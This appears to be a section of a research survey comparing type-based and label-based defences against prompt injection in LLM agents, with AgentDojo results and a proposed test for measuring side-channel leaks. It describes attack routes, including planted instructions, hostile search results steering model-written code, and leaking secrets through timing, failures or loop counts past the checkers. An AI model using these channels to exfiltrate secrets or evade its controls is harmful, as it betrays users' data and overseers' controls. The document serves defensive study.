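Another advantage of reusing an established library is that people have had time to find its mistakes. According to *IFC Inside* (2015), LIO's original method of labeling exceptions was partly wrong. Errors such as division by zero always passed straight through to trusted code, so untrusted code could use them to disrupt the application. LIO later adopted a simpler design.

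### Secrets in a wrapper

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* presents TACIT, in which an agent writes programs in Scala. In TACIT, a capability is a value that gives access to something, such as a folder or a website, whereas CaMeL uses the word for its labels. Scala's compiler can record in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. A function that uses none is called pure.

Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can compute with the contents only by handing a function to the wrapper's `map` operation, and `map` accepts only pure functions. In simplified notation, the last two lines of the desk program become:

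```
n = read_classified("desk")
n.map(x => if x >= 8 then fetch("weather"))
```

The compiler rejects the second line because the function uses the network. It accepts `n.map(x => x >= 8)`, but the result is also wrapped, and an `if` outside needs a plain true or false. So the agent cannot write a public call that depends on `n` through a branch. TACIT rejects every attempt before the program runs, as SPA does, while CaMeLoT and ELBA decide at run time.

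Compiler errors and program results both go back to the agent. If a program prints a wrapped value, the user's screen shows the real contents, while the agent receives `Classified(****)`. This string is always the same, so it also hides the secret's length.

TACIT doesn't ban exceptions, because division by zero, stack overflows and lack of memory can occur almost anywhere. Instead it catches them and turns them into ordinary values, which a program can put in a wrapper. It matters where this happens:

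```
n.map(x => 1 / (x - 11))
fetch("news")
```

If the error stays inside the wrapper, the website receives the same request for every `n`. If the surrounding software catches the error only at the end of the program, the website receives no request when `n` is 11, and the agent also learns that the program failed.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* excludes timing and termination from its guarantee. Its example is an agent that leaks a single bit by making the function inside `map` take longer for some secrets. But an agent can run many programs, and the paper assumes that the model behind it may be fully hostile. If such an agent can measure the delay, it could test one binary digit of `n` per run and find the whole number in four runs.

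The restricted version of Scala that agents must use also has no complete proof yet. The underlying type system has computer-checked proofs, but the paper leaves to future work the argument that the restrictions provide the intended guarantees.

### Reading the results of one program before writing the next

SPA's planning model writes its plan without reading any results. ELBA and TACIT are more flexible. In ELBA's bibliography example, a program can search DBLP, place the first result in a new prompt and call another agent. That agent reads the result and decides whether to search again or write to the file. A plan written in advance would need a branch for each possibility.

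This flexibility reopens the feedback path that planning in advance closes. The second program, *P*(*d*), now depends on the data *d* that the model has read. The checker still examines only the program, but its verdict can change when *d* changes. A hostile search result might lead the model to write code with type errors on every attempt. When the attempts run out, ELBA raises a run-time error, so the attacker has stopped the task without breaking any rule.

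If hostile text leads to a program that passes the check, the attacker can do more than with branch steering, which is limited to the paths in a finished plan. The attacker may be able to choose any program that the types permit.

ELBA uses labels to limit the damage. Once an agent has read a web page, LIO's current label includes that source and covers everything the agent does afterwards, even calls with constant arguments. LLMbda treats model-written code the same way. ELBA's retry loop is also part of the Haskell program, so labels can track it, which addresses Garby and colleagues' objection to CaMeL's retry loop.

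TACIT has no equivalent of the mark U. It keeps secrets from the agent's model, but the model can read web pages and act on their contents within its existing permissions. Suppose an agent may read a project folder and post to the company's public forum. A stranger's comment could lead it to post an unclassified file that the user would prefer to keep private. The compiler would accept the program because nothing in it is classified.

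### What a smaller language can rule out

Some leaks disappear if the language can't express them. SPA's plans contain no arithmetic, no templates for building text and no functions defined by the planning model, so a plan can't add 1 to a counter on each pass of a loop or divide by `n - 11`.

Each variable also receives only one value, and a variable created inside a branch disappears when the branch ends. The balance program depends on changing `tmp` and `rich` in some runs and not in others, so nobody can write it as an SPA plan. The checker therefore never has to combine two labels for one variable, and a skipped assignment can't leave a variable with an outdated label. These restrictions also mean that even adding up three payments requires a tool or the quarantined model.

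SPA's loops run once for each item in a list. They always end if the list is finite and every tool call ends, so they can't leak information by hanging. But the number of passes still depends on the length of the list. A loop over the user's payments may run three times for one user and forty times for another. To hide this number, the language would have to fix the number of passes in advance and fill the unused ones with dummy work.

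TACIT and ELBA allow a much richer language than SPA does, including recursion and functions that take other functions as input. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* points out that a precise analysis of how data flows through such programs can take time that grows exponentially with their size. SPA avoids this problem by leaving those features out. TACIT avoids it because each function's type lists the capabilities the function uses, so the compiler can check functions one at a time.

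Both ELBA and TACIT separate pure calculation from effects. Since pure code can't send anything, the checker can concentrate on the smaller part of the program that makes calls. Zhou and colleagues write that a program whose type is a whole number can't cause exceptions either. This is too strong for Haskell, where pure code can still run forever or divide by zero, which is the example *IFC Inside* gives.

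To remove exceptions, a language has to make every operation return a result type. In Python, the planning model would have to remember to use these safe operations. A type checker can enforce their use, because a program that treats a possible failure as a plain number won't compile. TACIT's compiler already does something similar by rejecting code that ignores the possibility that a value is missing. Agents often make this mistake and correct it after reading the compiler's message.

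### Failing tools, long lists and slow steps

A checker examines the program but not the tools it calls. A room-booking service may be allowed to receive the desk number and still fail because that desk is already taken. If the failure ends the program, no later public calls happen. TACIT's guarantee also doesn't cover external commands, because the compiler can't check what another program does.

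SPA's checker could treat every step that may fail on secret data as a branch, and keep S in the program-counter label from there on. The same rule in a run-time interpreter would stop most programs after they touched their first secret. Applying it before the run would be less disruptive if the planning model received the checker's verdict, since the message could be as simple as "move the fetch above line 2", and many plans would need no other change. The rule would still exclude tasks in which the public call has to wait for the result of the secret step.

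Lists of unknown length are harder to check in advance. A checker can accept or reject a loop that emails the minutes to everyone who attended a meeting, but it can't tell that an attacker has padded the list. Only the interpreter can count the names, and if it stops at a limit, the stop again depends on the data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that richer types could one day guarantee that a program stays within resource limits or uses a permission only once. Single-use permissions would prevent a program from paying twice with one approval. To cover retries as well, the system would have to remember which permissions earlier programs had used.

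None of the four systems blocks leaks through running time. The earlier program asks the quarantined model for a summary between its two fetches only if `n` is 8 or more. SPA accepts this program because the request has no effect outside the agent. For the same reason, TACIT accepts a slow calculation inside `map`, and ELBA accepts one inside a separate block. CaMeLoT's state machine does not represent duration.

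A checker could still find the largest timing differences. Model calls take seconds, while ordinary code takes a tiny fraction of a second, so the checker could count the model and tool calls on each side of a secret branch and reject the program if the counts differ and a public call follows. The planning model could then move the second fetch above the `if`. The check would miss a branch whose two sides make the same number of calls but where one side asks for a much longer answer.

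## What do the protections cost, and what have the tests measured?

When an interpreter refuses a call or a checker rejects a plan, the user's task often goes unfinished. Most researchers who measure this effect use AgentDojo, which simulates a workplace (email, calendar and files), a bank account, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Later versions have more than 900 combinations of a user task and an attack. In a typical combination, the user wants the agent to send a team leader a summary of unread emails, and the attacker wants it to send the user's calendar to an outside server.

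The attacker's instruction appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. After each run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated world, for instance whether money has moved (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). These checks produce a utility score, which is the share of user tasks the agent completed, and a security score, which is the share of attacks that failed.

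### RANDORI and CaMeL on the banking suite

Garby and colleagues tested RANDORI, their LLMbda agent, on the banking suite, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks. They ran each test three times with each of three models, for a total of 48 runs per model without an attack and 432 with one. They also ran CaMeL with two of the models, with its policy checks on and off.

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | 95% confidence interval | Tasks completed under attack |
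|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 56% to 94% | 65% of 432 runs |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 43% to 90% | 71% of 135 runs |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 11% to 64% | 30% of 233 runs |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 43% to 87% | 59% of 432 runs |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 49% to 92% | 72% of 144 runs |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 11% to 64% | 41% of 357 runs |

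Turning on policy checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half, while RANDORI, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL without checks. The intervals are wide because there are only 16 tasks, and repeating a task adds little information. Without attacks, even RANDORI's interval overlaps with that of CaMeL with checks on. The difference between these two is clearer under attack, but CaMeL's scores there exclude the many runs that did not finish.

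Garby and colleagues were also testing their own system under policies they had written, which were simpler than CaMeL's. This could explain part of RANDORI's advantage. CaMeL can also ask the user to approve a refused call, which might let some tasks succeed in real use.

### Attacks that fail before any policy check

RANDORI resisted the attack in all but 2 of its 1,296 attacked runs. Garby and colleagues point out that most of these attacks never test the labels. By their count, in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, a plan to summarize recent payments has no step that sends money.

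Only the other 47 pairs test enforcement. Attacks succeeded in two of RANDORI's 423 runs on these pairs, both with GPT-5.2 and both on the pair in which the attacker replaces a file that the user has asked the agent to obey. No attack succeeded against the other two models. But with only 47 different pairs, a perfect score is still compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

With its checks on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished. With GPT-5.2, that score excludes 201 of the 432 runs, but 194 of those 201 belong to the 97 easier pairs.

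Even the 47 harder pairs are a mild test, since CaMeL resisted 279 of 282 attacks on them with its policy checks off. Attacks also succeeded in two runs from the supposedly easy group, both on a task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model had written a loop with a branch for every tool, like the earlier to-do-list program. When Girrens and Wang switched off SPA's flow control, four attacks succeeded, all on this same task, and SPA resisted the other 945.

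Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in the benchmark's Slack suite. None of the 105 attacks succeeded against any of their four models in any format tested, with or without policies. They therefore built a harsher test for ELBA, their Haskell system. When a sub-agent received data containing a planted instruction, the test replaced the sub-agent's whole prompt with the attacker's text, so the sub-agent carried out the instruction as its task.

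Without policies, 16% to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 2,940 runs, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks, compared with 67% to 76% without policies. The absence of successful attacks is better evidence for enforcement because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

### What endorsement buys

Garby and colleagues also ran RANDORI without endorsement on two of the models they tested. Qwen3.7-plus completed 30 of 48 runs, down from 36 with endorsement, and MiMo-v2.5 completed 26, down from 31. Each drop equals about two of the 16 tasks. In the tasks that need endorsement, the agent has to read a file and act on its contents, for example by paying a bill.

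These two models resisted every attack in both settings, so the tests measured no loss of security from endorsement for them. Both of GPT-5.2's failures depended on endorsement, and Garby and colleagues say the attack fails without it. But they give no scores for GPT-5.2 without endorsement, so nobody can compare endorsement's benefit with its harm to security for the same model.

Endorsement explains only part of RANDORI's lead over CaMeL. With MiMo-v2.5, RANDORI completed 13 more runs than CaMeL with its checks on, and still completed eight more without endorsement. RANDORI's simpler policies may account for some of the remaining gap.

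### Why the published scores do not form a ranking

Other teams also report large losses when they switch on their policies.

| Test | System and suite | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, four models | ELBA, Slack | 14 to 18 of 21 tasks | 8 to 10 |
| Zhou and colleagues, four models | CaMeL, Slack | 13 to 17 of 21 tasks | 4 to 6 |
| Girrens and Wang, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA, all four suites | 53.0% | 29.0% |
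| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | FIDES, banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | FIDES, Slack | 63.8% | 47.6% |

The two columns can be compared within a row but mostly not across rows, because the teams used different models, suites and numbers of repetitions, and each decided what its policies should forbid. Each team also has to decide which data counts as untrusted, since AgentDojo has no explicit labels. Costa and colleagues, who note this, labelled every field that any attack in the benchmark targets, which a real developer could not do in advance. A system that has looser policies or labels less data as untrusted will complete more tasks even if its interpreter is no better.

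Scores change even when the system and suite stay the same. In earlier figures cited by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL completed 7 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies. It completed 4 to 6 in the newer test. In the earlier figures, TypeGuard, which Zhou and colleagues now appear to call ELBA, completed 15 tasks without policies and 8 with them.

The choice of model can also change which system scores higher. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* compares TACIT's results with figures from CaMeL's designers. On the travel suite, TACIT scores 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with o4-mini-high, CaMeL scores 74.3% and TACIT 68.6%.

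Security scores also need careful reading. TACIT had only one failure in 1,926 attacked trials. In that trial, the user wanted a room at one hotel, and an attacker had planted praise for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the attack as successful because the answer included the other hotel's name. Costa and colleagues checked FIDES's reported failures by hand and reduced the count with policies on from three to zero. In some of the cases they corrected, AgentDojo had counted an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the call.

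In one test, Costa and colleagues applied the same kinds of policy to FIDES and to a basic agent that reads every tool result directly. The basic agent's banking score fell from 98.8% to 37.5% because the first untrusted text it read restricted everything it did afterwards. FIDES's score fell much less because it keeps such text in variables.

With flow control on, SPA fails tasks mainly because its checker rejects the plan. The checker rejected about 53% of runs before any tool ran, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that requires trusted input. Hiding the descriptions of installed tools from the planning model reduced task completion even more. SPA then completed only 14.1% of tasks, even with flow control off, because it often failed to match the imaginary tools in the plan to real ones.

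The most useful comparison for side channels is between CaMeL's two modes, which differed by no more than 4% when Zhou and colleagues ran the Slack suite in both. STRICT mode's tracking of branches and loops therefore seems to add little overhead to CaMeL's other checks. However, programs for AgentDojo contain few branches, so the test may have made little use of this tracking. The result also doesn't show whether STRICT mode stopped any leak.

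Protections can make an agent slower as well as less able to complete tasks. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL in total, mostly because it calls a model again when new data arrives. Type checking adds little time. TACIT's compiler takes less than a second for a typical program, and in a separate benchmark of customer-service tasks, at most 8% of programs had to be rewritten after a compiler error.

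### What a perfect security score leaves out

AgentDojo's checks test whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and most do so by inspecting the final state of the simulated world. That state is usually the same whether the agent fetched a page once or eleven times. The checks also do not record when a request arrived, or what information the planning model received from an error.

Suppose three agents each hold the toy secret `n` and all resist the attack:

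| What happens | What the website's owner learns about `n` | AgentDojo's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The program fetches a public page `n` times | All four bits | Attack resisted |
| The interpreter refuses a fetch only if `n` is 8 or more | One bit | Attack resisted |
| A checker rejects the plan for every `n` | Nothing | Attack resisted |

The utility score doesn't distinguish leaky refusals from safe ones either. The second and third agents may both fail the task, but only the second agent's refusal depends on the secret.

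One of AgentDojo's Slack attacks comes close to testing a side channel, because it succeeds if the agent just opens a fixed web address. It accounted for 29 apparent failures in ELBA's harsher test, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no violation. Their policies allow such a visit but refuse any request made after the agent has read sensitive data. Their judgement is reasonable, but the benchmark cannot test whether a secret influenced the visit.

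TACIT's own security test gives an agent a software project with a folder of passwords and private documents, then checks whether any of that content appears in the agent's output. In 131 trials per model, nothing leaked when the secrets were in TACIT's wrapper. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. Because the test only searches for secret text, it would miss a leak through timing.

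No published study seems to measure how much an agent interpreter leaks through failures, loop counts or running time, although a short search could have missed one. The nearest work measures what models and agents reveal in text. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight commercial models had to protect a secret number while answering unrelated questions, and an attacker tried to recover the number from the answers. The same kind of attack extracted full Social Security numbers from a realistic agent. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) measures leaks through the arguments of tool calls and the text that tools return. An interpreter's labels are meant to control both kinds of flow, so neither study shows what leaks despite the labels.

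### A test that would count leaked bits

To measure side channels, a test could draw a secret number `n` at random before each run and store it where the agent would find it in ordinary work. It could be a desk number in a staff record or the number of payments in an account. The task has to use `n`, since an agent that never reads it cannot leak it. Everything else in the simulated world should stay the same between runs.

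The test would then keep a separate record for each observer. The website's record would contain the address and time of every request. The planning model's record would contain every message it received, including a bare "failed", and the third observer's record would contain the final answer and any logs. *Silent Egress* (2026) is a useful precedent because it judges leaks by an agent's network traffic instead of its text. The text can look harmless while a tool call sends data out.

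Next, a guessing program would study the records from half of the runs together with the true values of `n`. For the other half, it would see only the records and have to guess. With 16 equally likely values and no leak, it would be right 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%. If it is right with probability *V*, the leak is

log₂(16*V*) bits.

For the program that fetches a page `n` times, *V* is 1 and the leak is four bits. For the fetch under `if n >= 8`, *V* is 1/8 and the leak is one bit. The fetch under `if n == 7` gives the same two values, although on average it removes only 0.34 bits of uncertainty, so a good test would report the average too. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses such an average for attacks on language models. In its experiments, the number of queries an attacker needed was inversely proportional to the leak per query. If the same holds for interpreters, halving the leak per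 run would roughly double the number of runs an attacker needs.

Large leaks would be easy to detect. With 400 test runs, chance alone would move the guesser's 6.25% success rate by about 1.2 percentage points either way, while a one-bit leak would raise it to 12.5%. A leak that raised the rate only to 7%, or about 0.16 bits, would take more than 9,000 runs to detect. Those runs would need a lot of compute if a model wrote a new program for each one, but little if the interpreter ran stored programs.

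What a test measures also depends on where its programs come from. Stored programs such as the toy examples would show how much a channel can carry. Programs from an ordinary planning model would show how much leaks by accident, and programs from a model told to leak data would come closer to the worst case. Similarly, *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* first tests whether a channel can reveal the data when no model adds randomness, then measures what leaks with a real model. High leakage with the real model depended on prompts designed to cause it, so an interpreter might also leak far less in ordinary use than under attack.

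If the agent can retry, all attempts at one task should count as a single run. The measured leak to the planning model could then be compared with the ceilings calculated earlier, such as 3.5 bits for ten attempts that report only "failed".

The test itself would also need two checks. The guesser should do no better than chance if the agent never reads the secret, and should always be right if the program fetches a page `n` times. Even if the test passes both, a poor result from the guesser would not prove that an interpreter is safe, because a better guesser might find a pattern this one missed.

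The same runs would give a utility score. A designer could switch on one protection at a time and measure, for example, how many tasks fail when the planning model no longer receives the type of an error, and how many fewer bits leak.
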